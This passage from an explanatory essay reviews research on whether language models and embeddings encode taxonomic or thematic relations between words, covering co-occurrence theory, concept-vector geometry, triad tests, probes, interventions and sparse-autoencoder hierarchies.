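To test the theory, Nava and Wyart built vectors of 2,048 numbers for 11,735 nouns, calculating them from the co-occurrence scores instead of training word2vec itself. They then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, each with one word at the top, two below it, four below those and eight at the bottom. For each tree, they compared the leading eigenvectors predicted from the fitted curve with those of the actual vectors. The match was much closer than when they assigned the vectors to the wrong words, even when they only shuffled the vectors within a single tree.

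This comparison is not fully independent, because the curve and the vectors came from the same counts. It mainly tests whether individual families of words follow the average closely enough for the predicted pattern to appear.

Nava and Wyart's second test used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and is more independent because they fitted nothing to the model. They examined its unembedding vectors, one for each word or fragment in its vocabulary. The model chooses the next word by comparing its final representation of the text with all of these vectors. They also matched the predicted pattern better than the shuffled ones did.

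Nava and Wyart also gave Gemma and a small Llama model single words such as "Cat" and took the representations from the middle layer. These matched the theory better than shuffled vectors did, but much less closely than the unembedding vectors did. A single word without a sentence may be a poor way to bring out what a middle layer represents. Still, the close match is with the vectors that Gemma uses to choose words, and the model does much of its sentence processing before that step.

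The theory also covers only models like word2vec. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified model of next-word prediction, and concepts in that model also emerge from the leading components of the training statistics. Neither theory yet explains how a full language model uses context to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. Nava and Wyart left out words with no single dominant sense.

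### Another explanation of the same geometry

Nava and Wyart's account competes with an earlier one by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024). In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, they define the vector for "animal" by the effect it should have when added to the model's final representation. It should make words for animals more likely without changing the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. If those odds changed, the vector would stand for some mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

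Under this definition, every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector, since otherwise adding the vector would favour some animal words over others. The difference between the mammal and bird vectors must also be perpendicular to the animal vector. The bird vector is then the animal vector plus a separate part for what distinguishes birds from other animals.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, and the remaining words fitted it about as well as the theory predicts. Adding the vector that leads from plants to animals raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across pairs of words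 was 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds for a particular pair by more than three.

Park and colleagues added the animal vector at the last step, where the change in log-odds between two words depends only on the vector and those words, not on the preceding text. The experiment therefore confirms the geometry of the unembedding vectors, but it does not show that Gemma uses the animal vector when it reasons about animals, or how the model arrives at its final representation.

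Critics also questioned whether the right angles mean anything. Park and colleagues first rescale the vectors so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar geometry for categories of random objects, and even for vectors taken before any training. Two random vectors with thousands of numbers each are nearly always close to perpendicular. If they have as many numbers as Gemma's vectors, their cosine is typically about 0.02 above or below zero.

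In the four-word case, a made-up category of birds and trees would also pass Park and colleagues' test. If the vector for "animal" is the average of the vectors for bird and fish, the difference between bird and "animal" is exactly at right angles to "animal", as they predict. But the same is true for the average of any two vectors of equal length, including bird and tree.

Park replied that the original experiments lacked good enough baselines and that a later version of the paper added them. If high dimensions alone explained the result, comparing a category with a randomly chosen "parent" should also give right angles, but it did not. To deal with made-up categories, Park and colleagues estimated each parent and child from separately chosen samples of their words. These categories then gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the geometry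 reflects real categories.

Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry is real but offer a simpler explanation. They built vectors using only their fitted curve, applied Park and colleagues' test, and again found angles close to 90 degrees between each parent and what its child adds. Nothing required those vectors to predict words or answer questions, so the right angles alone are not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for handling categories.

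The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Park and colleagues describe what a clean concept vector would be like if a model had one, but do not try to explain why training would produce it. Nava and Wyart explain where it could come from, and their account also correctly predicts that the same geometry appears in word2vec and that broad splits come before fine ones. They go too far in concluding that usefulness does not drive the geometry. Their results show that co-occurrence is enough to produce it, but a language model trained to predict text might also benefit from keeping categories apart, and no experiment has separated the two causes in Gemma. A model could also use a structure it learned from word counts.

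### What the average leaves out

In WordNet, dogs are animals and leashes are artefacts, so the two are many steps apart, and the fitted curve gives them a score of almost zero. In text they occur together far more often than the curve predicts. ε stands for this excess, which the theory leaves out.

Nava and Wyart correctly argue that small deviations from the average only blur the predicted pattern, but a thematic link can be a large deviation. For example, "bird" and "tree" are in different branches of the taxonomy, yet birds nest in trees. If the two words occur together about 67% more often than chance, their score rises from 0.014 to 0.5, with everything else in the four-word case unchanged.

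The leading eigenvector then no longer has the same value for every word. Its values for bird and tree are about three times those for fish and flower, so it mostly reflects the nesting link. The next eigenvector still separates animals from plants. If we keep only these two numbers for each word, the cosine of bird and tree is 0.87 and the cosine of bird and fish is 0.57. A single thematic link, of a strength ordinary text could easily produce, has become stronger than the taxonomic one, but a researcher who looked for the split between animals and plants would still find it.

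It is hard to tell from Nava and Wyart's results how common such links are in their data. Their plots of M against distance show how precisely they measured the average, but not how much pairs at the same distance differ. They removed all words except nouns and used a wide window of 16 nouns on either side, which often reached into neighbouring sentences, although nearer nouns counted for more. Wide windows tend to favour thematic relations. In most cases, their tests could not have detected a link between dogs and leashes, because a tree that starts from "organism" contains dogs and wolves but no leashes.

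Their results therefore show that taxonomic structure can come from co-occurrence, but not that thematic structure is weak or absent. One could test for thematic structure by subtracting the fitted curve from the real scores and calculating the eigenvectors of the remainder. If these eigenvectors grouped dogs with leashes and birds with nests, the same counts that produce the taxonomic tree would also contain a thematic structure. One could then look for that structure in Gemma's unembedding vectors.

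## How to test which relation a model encodes

A language model can learn both relations from text, so researchers need to test which of them a particular model has learned. They can ask the model which things go together, measure how similar its representations are, compare thousands of these similarities with human ratings, or change a representation and see whether the model's answers change. Only changing a representation can show that the model uses a relation.

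### Asking the model

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. The models had to pick the two most closely related words from triads such as seagull, sky and dog. Pairing seagull with dog is taxonomic because both are animals, while pairing seagull with sky is thematic because seagulls fly in the sky. Each model answered 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. Higher scores meant more thematic pairings and fewer taxonomic ones, as in Ji and colleagues' test of bilingual students.

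Both models favoured thematic pairings, GPT-4o (8.10 on average) more than ERNIE (6.04). This reverses the difference between Chinese and American students, so a model's preference does not simply match that of people in the country where it was developed. The language of the question seemed to make no difference, with averages of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models relate these words in much the same way in both languages.

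However, language had opposite effects on the two models, and these cancel out in the averages. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Since every condition had the same number of runs, GPT-4o must have scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English.

| | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |

Language therefore changed each model's score by about 1.5 points. GPT-4o became more thematic in Chinese, like the students from Mainland China, while ERNIE became less thematic.

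The scores are precise, but only for these triads. Running one model a hundred times on the same questions is not equivalent to asking a hundred people. More runs would not show how the model responds to other words or a different instruction.

In a better-known study of language and culture, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT and ERNIE psychological tests in Chinese and English. The answers were more "holistic" in Chinese, giving more weight to context and relationships, and more "analytic" in English. In the tests of thinking style, as Dolan (2026) describes them in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, the models judged whether people's behaviour came from their personality or their situation, whether an implausible conclusion followed from its premises, and how likely things were to change. Psychologists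 associate holistic thinking with thematic pairing, but these tests did not include triads, so they did not measure whether the models preferred thematic to taxonomic matches when answering in Chinese.

The models that Lu and colleagues tested, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, are now old, and the effect may not hold for later ones. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight newer models. Each main test had 30 to 60 items, compared with 4 to 12 in Lu and colleagues' study. They found little overall effect of language. In the test about the causes of behaviour, three of the eight models answered differently in the two languages, but not all in the same direction. The models' age may not fully explain the different results, because Sun and Wang wrote new items (Lu and colleagues had not released theirs) and made the models give reasons for their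 answers.

Lu and colleagues also found that they could change GPT's answers with one sentence in the prompt telling it to play a Chinese person. Its answers therefore depend on the prompt as well as on what the model has learned. People's choices in the Brazilian triads likewise changed with the wording of the question.

Close agreement between a model's choices and people's may not show which relation the model relies on. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* used "remote" triads, which are sets of three randomly chosen words. Most of the words are only weakly related, but people still tend to agree on which two belong together. GPT-4 predicted these choices very well, even better than choices among very similar things. This suggests that GPT-4 has learned a lot about how people relate things, including things they rarely compare. But the closest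 two of three random words may be of the same kind, occur in the same events, or merely be associated, and GPT-4 could match people's choices whichever of these relations links them.

A forced choice between a thematic and a taxonomic match shows which relation is more salient, in models as in people, but not whether the other is also available. It is therefore better to offer only one related option at a time. The researcher should also vary the wording and the order of the options, and write new triads, because published ones may be in the model's training data.

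Priming avoids asking the model for a comparison. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an experiment with BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Putting "airplane" before "I want to become a ..." made BERT more likely to fill the gap with "pilot". The two words are thematically related but also strongly associated, so either relation could explain the result, as in the early priming studies with people. A researcher could check whether association alone produces priming by including pairs such as "couch" and "potato", which are only associated.

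### Measuring similarity inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's representations can measure how close "dog" is to "wolf" and to "leash" without asking the model any questions. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) did this in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, using small models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. They trained some models on ordinary spelling and others on a transcription of speech sounds, with or without marks for pauses and intonation.

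Ku and Pierrehumbert took words that children learn early and averaged each word's final-layer vectors over up to 30 short excerpts from conversations with children. They then calculated each target word's cosine similarity to a word from the same category, a thematic partner from another category, and an unrelated word. For "cat", the thematic partner was "milk".

The same-category word was closer than the thematic partner in 49% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. The models trained with marks for intonation scored highest. Ku and Pierrehumbert treat this figure as their main measure of taxonomic organisation, but like a triad, it compares the two relations instead of measuring each separately. A model could score 50% because it encodes neither relation or because it encodes both equally well.

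In the larger model trained on ordinary spelling, the same-category word was closer to the target than the thematic partner 57% of the time, and closer than the unrelated word 86% of the time. If thematic partners were no closer to the target than unrelated words, the first figure would also be near 86%. This model therefore seems to encode both relations, at fairly similar strengths.

The differences between the models are much less certain. Only about 30 target words had a usable thematic partner, and each had just one, which Ku and Pierrehumbert chose by hand. They compared each partner with ten draws from the target's category, which gave 300 comparisons. If a model places "cow" very close to "milk", it may get all ten comparisons for "cow" wrong, so the 300 comparisons carry less information than comparisons for 300 different target words would. Ku and Pierrehumbert also trained each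 model only once, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance in training.

### Crossing the two relations

To measure each relation separately, a researcher needs pairs that have both relations, pairs that have neither, and pairs that have only one. For "dog", these could be sheep (both), teapot (neither), leash (thematic only) and wolf (taxonomic only). Suppose a researcher collects many pairs of each type and gets the following mean cosines, which are invented:

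| | Different kinds | Same kind |
|---|---|---|
| No shared event | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shared event | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Being of the same kind adds 0.30 for pairs with no shared event (0.50 − 0.20) and 0.25 for pairs with one (0.70 − 0.45). The taxonomic effect is the average of these, 0.275. Sharing an event adds 0.25 for pairs of different kinds (0.45 − 0.20) and 0.20 for pairs of the same kind (0.70 − 0.50), so the thematic effect is 0.225. This model encodes both relations, and the taxonomic one only slightly more strongly.

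A forced choice uses only two of the four cells, the purely taxonomic pairs (0.50) and the purely thematic pairs (0.45), and would show only that the taxonomic pairs have the higher mean cosine. Suppose another model has a mean cosine of 0.25 for all pairs of the same kind and 0.20 for all other pairs. Its taxonomic effect is 0.05 and its thematic effect is zero. The two cells again differ by 0.05, so a forced choice could give the same result for a model that strongly encodes both relations and for one that weakly encodes a single relation.

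The crossed design also shows whether the relations interact. If their effects added up, pairs with both relations would score 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25, or 0.75. They score 0.70, so the interaction is −0.05. This small negative interaction may only reflect the scale, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and effects tend to shrink as it gets higher.

Real pairs do not fit neatly into four cells. A dog is less similar to a sheep than to a wolf, so pairs with both relations, such as dog and sheep, might score lower only because their taxonomic relation is weaker. Even carefully chosen taxonomic partners, like those in Xu and colleagues' experiment, tend to share events to some degree. The researcher should therefore have people rate every pair on both relations, then use the ratings either to match the cells or to replace them.

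### What else can change a cosine

Word frequency can affect the result if one set of pairs contains rarer words than the other. For example, "leash" is less common than "cat", and a model may represent it less accurately because it appears less often in the training data. Direct association can also raise the cosine of some pairs, so the researcher should measure and account for both.

Another problem is that a language model's vectors often point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words have a high cosine. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by subtracting the average vector of its whole vocabulary from every word's vector. Without this step, cosines can hide real differences. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compared raw cosines for synonyms, antonyms and random pairs, and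 found that they were almost the same in the middle layers of three models. A probe could still distinguish the relations, so the models did encode the differences.

Words with several senses cause a different problem. "Mouse" is taxonomically related to "rat", but in writing about computers it often occurs with "keyboard". If a model's vector for "mouse" mixes the two senses, its cosine with "keyboard" will be high even in a sentence about animals. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined how much a shared word form, as opposed to a shared sense, affects cosine similarity. In GPT-2, the paper's index of this effect fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last, as the model separated the senses. In ELECTRA, the index fell to 0.25 halfway through and then rose to 0.54, so deeper layers don't always separate senses better.

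Placing each word in a sentence makes its sense clearer, but the sentence then becomes part of what the researcher measures. *CALE* (2025) uses a benchmark in which people rate the similarity of the same two words in two different passages. CALE's models predicted how the ratings changed between passages with correlations of 0.63 to 0.73. A single cosine for "dog" and "wolf" is therefore an average over the contexts the researcher happened to use.

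The best layer to test depends on how researchers obtain the vectors. Schiekiera and colleagues compared similarities between word vectors inside eight models with similarities based on the models' answers. When each word appeared in a prompt that drew attention to it, such as a question about its meaning, the match was best about 30% of the way through the layers. When they averaged a word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the match was best at about 72%. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested whole sentences and found that paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. Diera and Scherp's probes also tended to do best around the middle, but the peaks were broad and their positions uncertain.

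A researcher who measures the taxonomic effect at every layer and reports the largest will overestimate it. To avoid this, the researcher can use one set of words to choose the layer and another to measure the effect.

The formula used to measure similarity can also change the result. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared a language model's representations with two sets of human ratings: SimLex-999, which separates similarity from association, and MTurk-771, which mostly measures relatedness. Cosine similarity correlated 0.71 with SimLex-999 and 0.67 with MTurk-771. These figures are too close to support the paper's conclusion that cosine captures similarity "instead of relatedness". When the paper instead compared the rank order of the numbers in each pair of vectors, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.76.

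### Comparing whole sets of similarities

Researchers can also compare all the similarities among a set of words at once, rather than only a few types of pair. For 100 words, they fill a 100-by-100 table with the cosine between the model's vectors for each pair of words. They fill a second table with people's ratings of the same pairs. The correlation between the two tables measures how well the model's similarities match people's. This method, called representational similarity analysis, works even though people's ratings are not vectors, because it compares only the similarities.

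The result depends on what the ratings measure. Many older benchmarks rate word pairs on a single scale. SimLex-999 mainly measures similarity, while WordSim-353 and MEN measure broad relatedness. Xiao and colleagues point out that words can be related in this way just because they occur in similar contexts. For example, "hot" and "cold" score highly, although they do not play complementary roles in an event. A model that does well on a relatedness benchmark may still be poor at thematic relations.

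Separate ratings for the two relations are better. A set by Landrigan and Mirman contains 659 word pairs that people rated on both. Xiao and colleagues used it to test several ways of scoring word pairs, with these rank correlations:

| Method | Taxonomic ratings | Thematic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of BERT vectors | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Cosine of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large vectors | 0.35 | 0.18 |
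| Closeness in WordNet | 0.62 | −0.37 |

The OpenAI vectors lean toward taxonomic relations and the BERT vectors show no clear lean, but neither set matches people closely on either scale. Xiao and colleagues took the vectors from single words rather than ordinary sentences, which may partly explain the weak match.

WordNet's correlation with the thematic ratings is probably negative because most pairs in the set are strong on one relation and weak on the other. A measure that tracks people's taxonomic ratings will therefore tend to correlate negatively with their thematic ratings, even if, like WordNet, it has little information about thematic relations.

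A negative correlation between the thematic and taxonomic ratings can also make a good model look mediocre. Suppose the two ratings have the same spread and a correlation of −0.5, and a model's similarity for each pair is exactly the sum of the pair's two ratings. This model has captured both relations perfectly, but its similarities correlate only 0.5 with each rating.

The solution is to estimate both effects together. For each pair of words i and j, the researcher fits

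s(i, j) = a + b₁T(i, j) + b₂H(i, j) + b₃A(i, j) + b₄F(i, j) + error

Here s is the model's similarity, T and H are people's taxonomic and thematic ratings, A is the strength of association, and F measures how common the words are. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the taxonomic and thematic effects, each with the other factors held constant. In the example with the sum of two ratings, both would be 1. This method serves the same purpose as the crossed design but uses ratings instead of four cells. The researcher can add the product of T and H to test for an interaction.

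Subtracting the thematic score from the taxonomic score shows which way a model leans, but not whether it has learned much about either relation. Xiao and colleagues calculated this gap for their topic models, and it predicted performance on three practical tasks better than either score alone. But two of the models scored low on both relations, and their gaps were similar to those of models with a taxonomic lean.

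Schiekiera and colleagues compared each model's internal similarities between 5,000 common nouns with its behaviour instead of human ratings. In one task, the model was given a word with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 rounds, every other noun appeared once as an option. In another task, the model gave five free associations to each word, 126 times. Two words counted as similar if they tended to produce the same answers.

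The internal similarities correlated 0.43 on average with those from the forced choices, but only 0.18 with those from free association. The forced-choice correlation was higher for common words (0.47) than for less common ones (0.37). The internal similarities correlated much more strongly (0.74) with the average similarities inside the other seven models, so the models seem to organise these nouns in much the same way.

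The advantage of forced choice does not show that the representations are more taxonomic than associative. The models could pick either kind of partner in the forced choices, and Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how sparse the free associations were. Comparing answers in this way also measures a second-order similarity. Even if a model always answered "leash" to "dog", the two words would be similar in the table only if they also led to the same other answers. A researcher interested in thematic relations should therefore keep the direct answers as well.

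### Information the model has but does not use

All the measurements so far show at most that a model contains information about a relation. A probe can detect this information even when cosines do not reveal it. Diera and Scherp trained probes on word pairs from WordNet. Some pairs were synonyms, some were antonyms, some were unrelated, and others matched a word with a more general or more specific one, such as dog with animal or dog with beagle. They put the pairs into short sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". No word in the test pairs had appeared in the training pairs, so the probes could not succeed by memorising the training pairs.

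In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms, 84% for more specific words, 75% for more general words and 74% for synonyms. Guessing among the five types would give 20%. The set did not include thematic pairs, such as dog and leash, or pairs of the same kind at the same level, such as dog and wolf, so the results do not show whether Llama encodes thematic or taxonomic relations more strongly.

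A probe's accuracy can depend a lot on the wording of its input. When the sentence was changed to "dog occurs with animal", accuracy averaged over all layers fell from 72% to 47%, although accuracy at the best layer did not fall. With only the two words, the average was 55%. A researcher who tested the new wording at a single layer might have concluded that the model did not represent the relation.

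Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information. In the earlier example, the model has one number for canids and one for walks, and dog is (3, 3), wolf is (4, 0) and leash is (0, 4). Suppose the model learns that dogs have a new property, and determines whether something else has it by multiplying that thing's second number by dog's. Leash gets 12 and wolf gets 0, so the model extends the property to leashes but not wolves. A probe could use the first number to identify dogs and wolves as canids, but changing dog's first number from 3 to 0 would not affect the model's answers.

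A real model could have such unused information because a different task requires it. For example, it may need to represent dogs as canids to continue "wolves, foxes and", and still represent them that way when it answers a question that doesn't depend on taxonomic kind. Researchers who claim that a model uses kind should therefore name the task.

Correlations with the model's own predictions do not establish which relation it encodes either. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* reports that a word's surprisal under GPT-2 tends to be lower when its vector is similar to those of the words before it (r = −0.48), but notes that there was no direct evidence that this similarity caused the predictions. The same text statistics could have produced both.

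To test whether a model uses a relation it encodes, researchers have to intervene on its representations. Diera and Scherp selected the SAE features with the most weight in a probe for one relation, at most 1% of the dictionary, and added them to the representations of unrelated pairs. In Llama 3.1, this raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to that relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing the features from pairs that did have the relation changed the probe's answer from right to wrong in 24% to 62% of cases. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect.

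But Diera and Scherp measured the effect on the probe, not on what Llama wrote, and they say they do not claim an effect on Llama's predictions. They had chosen the features because the probe relied on them, so it is not very surprising that changing them changed the probe's answer. In the canid example, setting dog's first number to zero would also make the probe fail completely without changing the model's behavior. To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to measure the model's own answers, as Rodriguez and colleagues did in their intervention study of how models extend new properties.

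Such experiments can wrongly suggest either that a model uses a relation or that it doesn't. A large change can make a representation so unlike those in training that the model answers every question differently. The researcher should therefore compare the change with one of the same size in a random direction, and check that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Conversely, removing a feature may have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere. In Llama, adding the features for "more general word" changed the probe's output in 69% of cases, but removing them did so in only 35%. Diera and Scherp suggest that the model stores this relation redundantly. If so, a removal that has no effect is weak evidence that the model does not use the relation, and it is better to try adding the information too.

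### The least that would show a model "encodes kind"

Two tests would be enough to justify the claim that a model encodes kind, if "encodes" means that the model both has the information and uses it.

The first test uses a crossed set of word pairs with human ratings for both relations. The taxonomic effect should remain when thematic ratings, association and word frequency are held constant. It should also appear in more than one sentence wording and in words not used to choose the layer. Some pairs need to separate kind from resemblance, or the model could pass by grouping things that look alike or live in the same places. For example, a dolphin resembles a shark in shape and habitat, but it is a mammal, like a cow. Accounting for people's ratings of resemblance should reduce the taxonomic effect somewhat without removing it.

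The first test can show only that information about kind is decodable. The second tests whether changing the model's representations changes its answers. The researcher uses the first set of words to find a direction in the representations that separates pairs of the same kind from other pairs. She then tells the model that an unfamiliar animal, the "dax", contains a substance called omat, and asks whether wolves contain it too. Moving the representation of "dax" towards canids should make the model more likely to say yes. Moving it the same distance in a random direction, or in a direction that separates thematic pairs, should have much less effect.

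She should also tell the model that the dax has fleas and ask whether the blanket it sleeps on has them too. The shift towards canids should barely change this answer, since fleas can spread to a blanket from any animal that sleeps on it. If the shift changes the answer about the blanket as much as the one about wolves, the direction probably represents general relatedness rather than kind.

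## What sparse features and probes pick out

If the texts or pictures that most activate an SAE feature all involve dogs, researchers will probably label the feature "dog", but it could respond to dogs and nothing else (a kind), to any text about keeping pets (a topic), or to whatever one might see on a walk in the park (a setting). The strongest examples could involve dogs in all three cases, so less typical examples are more informative. A feature for the kind should be active for a dog on a ship and inactive for a leash in a shop.

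Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue for topics. They assume that a document's vector D is a sum of many small contributions, each pointing in the direction of one topic. The most probable topic strengths a are then the ones that minimise

|D − Wa|² / 2σ² + β Σ aₖ

Here the columns of W are the topic directions, σ² is the amount of noise, and β sets the penalty on large strengths. A common type of SAE is trained to minimise the same quantity, so Girrbach and Akata conclude that its features are "thematic components", where "thematic" means belonging to a topic.

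The derivation is sound, but it doesn't require the directions to stand for topics. If a vector were a sum of "canid", "furry" and "tame", the same formula would recover those instead. Girrbach and Akata also use one vector for a whole document or image, which mixes all of the content. Researchers who study language models usually train SAEs on the vector at a single word, where kinds are more likely to appear.

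### Links from joint activation

If features stand for kinds, they should form a hierarchy. Every poodle is a dog, so a "dog" feature should be active whenever a "poodle" feature is. Researchers often reverse this reasoning and infer that "dog" is the parent of "poodle" because it is active whenever "poodle" is.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, did this for SAEs trained on image models. For each pair of features, they calculated the share of the child's total activation that came from images where the parent was also active. This is roughly the probability that the parent is active given that the child is. They linked the two features when the share reached 0.9.

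Suppose a "dog" feature is active on 10,000 images, and two other features have these invented counts:

| Feature | Images where it is active | "Dog" also active | P(dog given feature) | P(feature given dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 500 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Leash | 400 | 376 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

Both features become children of "dog". The last column sets the direction of the link, since most images of dogs show neither a poodle nor a leash. The counts don't distinguish "is a kind of" from "belongs to the scene of". Raising the threshold to 1 wouldn't help, because features are imperfect, so even a true link between kinds would fail to reach it.

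Unusual images would help distinguish thematic links from taxonomic ones. Adding photographs of leashes on shop hooks should lower the probability that an image with a leash also contains a dog, but a poodle is a dog in any set of photographs. A researcher who wants a taxonomy therefore has to test the links on images that separate things usually seen together.

### What the vision hierarchies contain

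Grandien and colleagues define a child in a hierarchy as something more specific within the scope of its parent. This covers "tennis is a sport", but it also puts "tennis racket" under "tennis". The second link is thematic, because a racket is used in tennis but is not a kind of tennis. The definition is reasonable for helping people navigate thousands of features, but a hierarchy can satisfy it without being a taxonomy.

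They set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy and a way to measure each:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are |
| Abstractness | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the images for a parent's different children are |
| Activation implication | P(parent active given child active) |
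| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as active as the child, when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's activation rises with that of its most active child |

"Leash" under "dog" could score well on all of these measures. Pictures of dogs on leashes are probably more alike than pictures of dogs in general, and they resemble pictures of dogs in collars. Grandien and colleagues checked the abstractness measure against the categories of ImageNet, an established taxonomy of images, and the child was more specific in 94% of the links. This shows that a real taxonomy scores well, but testing whether the measures favour taxonomies would also require scoring a thematic hierarchy to see whether it does worse.

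The study compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,140 features. The table shows the results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Depth is the deepest level, averaged over three training runs.

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3.7 | Children more specific than parents, but activation strengths inconsistent |
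| Weighted groups | 974 | 2.7 | No better than standard |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | Mostly abstract features, with no clear order of abstractness |
| Nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 5.7 | Parents and children active together more often |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 2.0 | Joint activation by design, but parents usually more specific than children |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | No hierarchy passed the threshold and clean-up |

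The trends were similar for two other image models, so they seem to depend more on how researchers train the SAE than on which image model they use.

The activation-implication score comes closest to measuring a relation like "every poodle is a dog", but it is the least informative score here. Grandien and colleagues linked features only where the parent was nearly always active when the child was, so the score was bound to be high. In the built-in hierarchy, the design guarantees a high score. When they instead linked features with similar directions, the score fell substantially.

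A deeper hierarchy is not necessarily a better taxonomy either. With nested sparsity limits, about 1,700 of the features overlapped with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one, so many of the apparent subkinds may be near-duplicates.

The examples that Grandien and colleagues show from this SAE mix several relations:

| Child | Parent | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
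| Hen | Chicken | Kind |
| Egg | Chicken | Thematic relation: hens lay eggs |
| Angel | Bird | Resemblance: wings and feathers |
| Billiard table | Pool | The word "pool" |

They attribute the last link to CLIP's training captions, which use the same word for the game and the water. A less sensible link placed moons and plants under a feature for birds against an open sky. The same rule produced all these links, so finding "hen" under "chicken" in a hierarchy gives little reason to think that its other links are taxonomic.

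### Feature absorption

Training an SAE can produce a "dog" feature that isn't active for every dog. Suppose a model represents a poodle as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "poodle in particular". An SAE with a feature for each vector needs both at strength 1, a total of 2. An SAE with a single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same sum with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because training penalises total strength or limits how many features can be active at once, it favours the second solution. The "poodle" feature has then absorbed "dog", and the "dog" feature is active for every dog except poodles.

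Grandien and colleagues call this the hard form of absorption. They also describe a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. A substantial number of parents showed this pattern in every type of SAE with a hierarchy.

Absorption can make a hierarchy look more thematic than the model's concepts are. If "poodle" absorbs "dog", the two are rarely active together and their link disappears, while "leash" may still be active alongside "dog" and stay linked to it. The link between "leash" and "dog" can disappear instead, because a leash nearly always comes with a dog and an SAE can gain just as much sparsity by folding "dog" into "leash".

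### Building the hierarchy in

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed the SAE with the built-in hierarchy in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. It has a layer of general features, each with its own small SAE of 16 or 64 more specific features. A specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have only one active child at a time. The design follows Park and colleagues' account, in which the vector for "corgi" would include the vector for "dog".

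Muchane and colleagues trained it on a billion vectors from one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. It rebuilt the vectors better than a standard SAE and showed less absorption. It also depended less on the language of the text. When they translated 1,000 English passages into French and compared the eight most active features at the end of each version, an average of 8.4 of the 16 features appeared in only one version, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE.

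Only some of the examples in the hierarchy are taxonomic, such as "Midwestern states" under "US states" and "who" under "question words". "Divorce" is under "marriage", but a divorce ends a marriage and is not a kind of one. "Stanford" is under "Bay Area" because of where it is. The design ensures that the child never appears without the parent, which can happen in text for many reasons besides the child being a kind of the parent.

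Grandien and colleagues got worse results with this design, because many of the specific features had no clear meaning. This may not carry over to text, since they trained on images and used only 361 general features, while Muchane and colleagues used up to about 16,000. However, Muchane and colleagues mostly showed cases where the specific features were strongly active, which probably makes the hierarchy look tidier than it is.

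Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, supplied the taxonomy instead of relying on the SAE to find it. They stacked three SAEs, one for each level. For animals, the first SAE had a reserved feature for each of 18 animals, the second for each of six classes, such as mammal and insect, and the third for each of two broader groups. The training questions were labelled only with the animal. To get the label for the next level, they added up the first SAE's probabilities for the animals in each class and took the class with the highest total, so a question about a cow also trained the "mammal" feature.

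They tested it on GPT-2 small, an old language model, after training the model on the relevant facts, including each animal's class. For comparison, they took an ordinary SAE and chose the feature that best singled out each concept.

| Test on animals | TaxoSAE | Ordinary SAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of a trained animal | 87% | 53% | 17% |
| Class of a new animal | 64% | 26% | 17% |
| Broad group of a new animal | 76% | 57% | 50% |
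| Question about a class itself | 48% | 23% | 17% |
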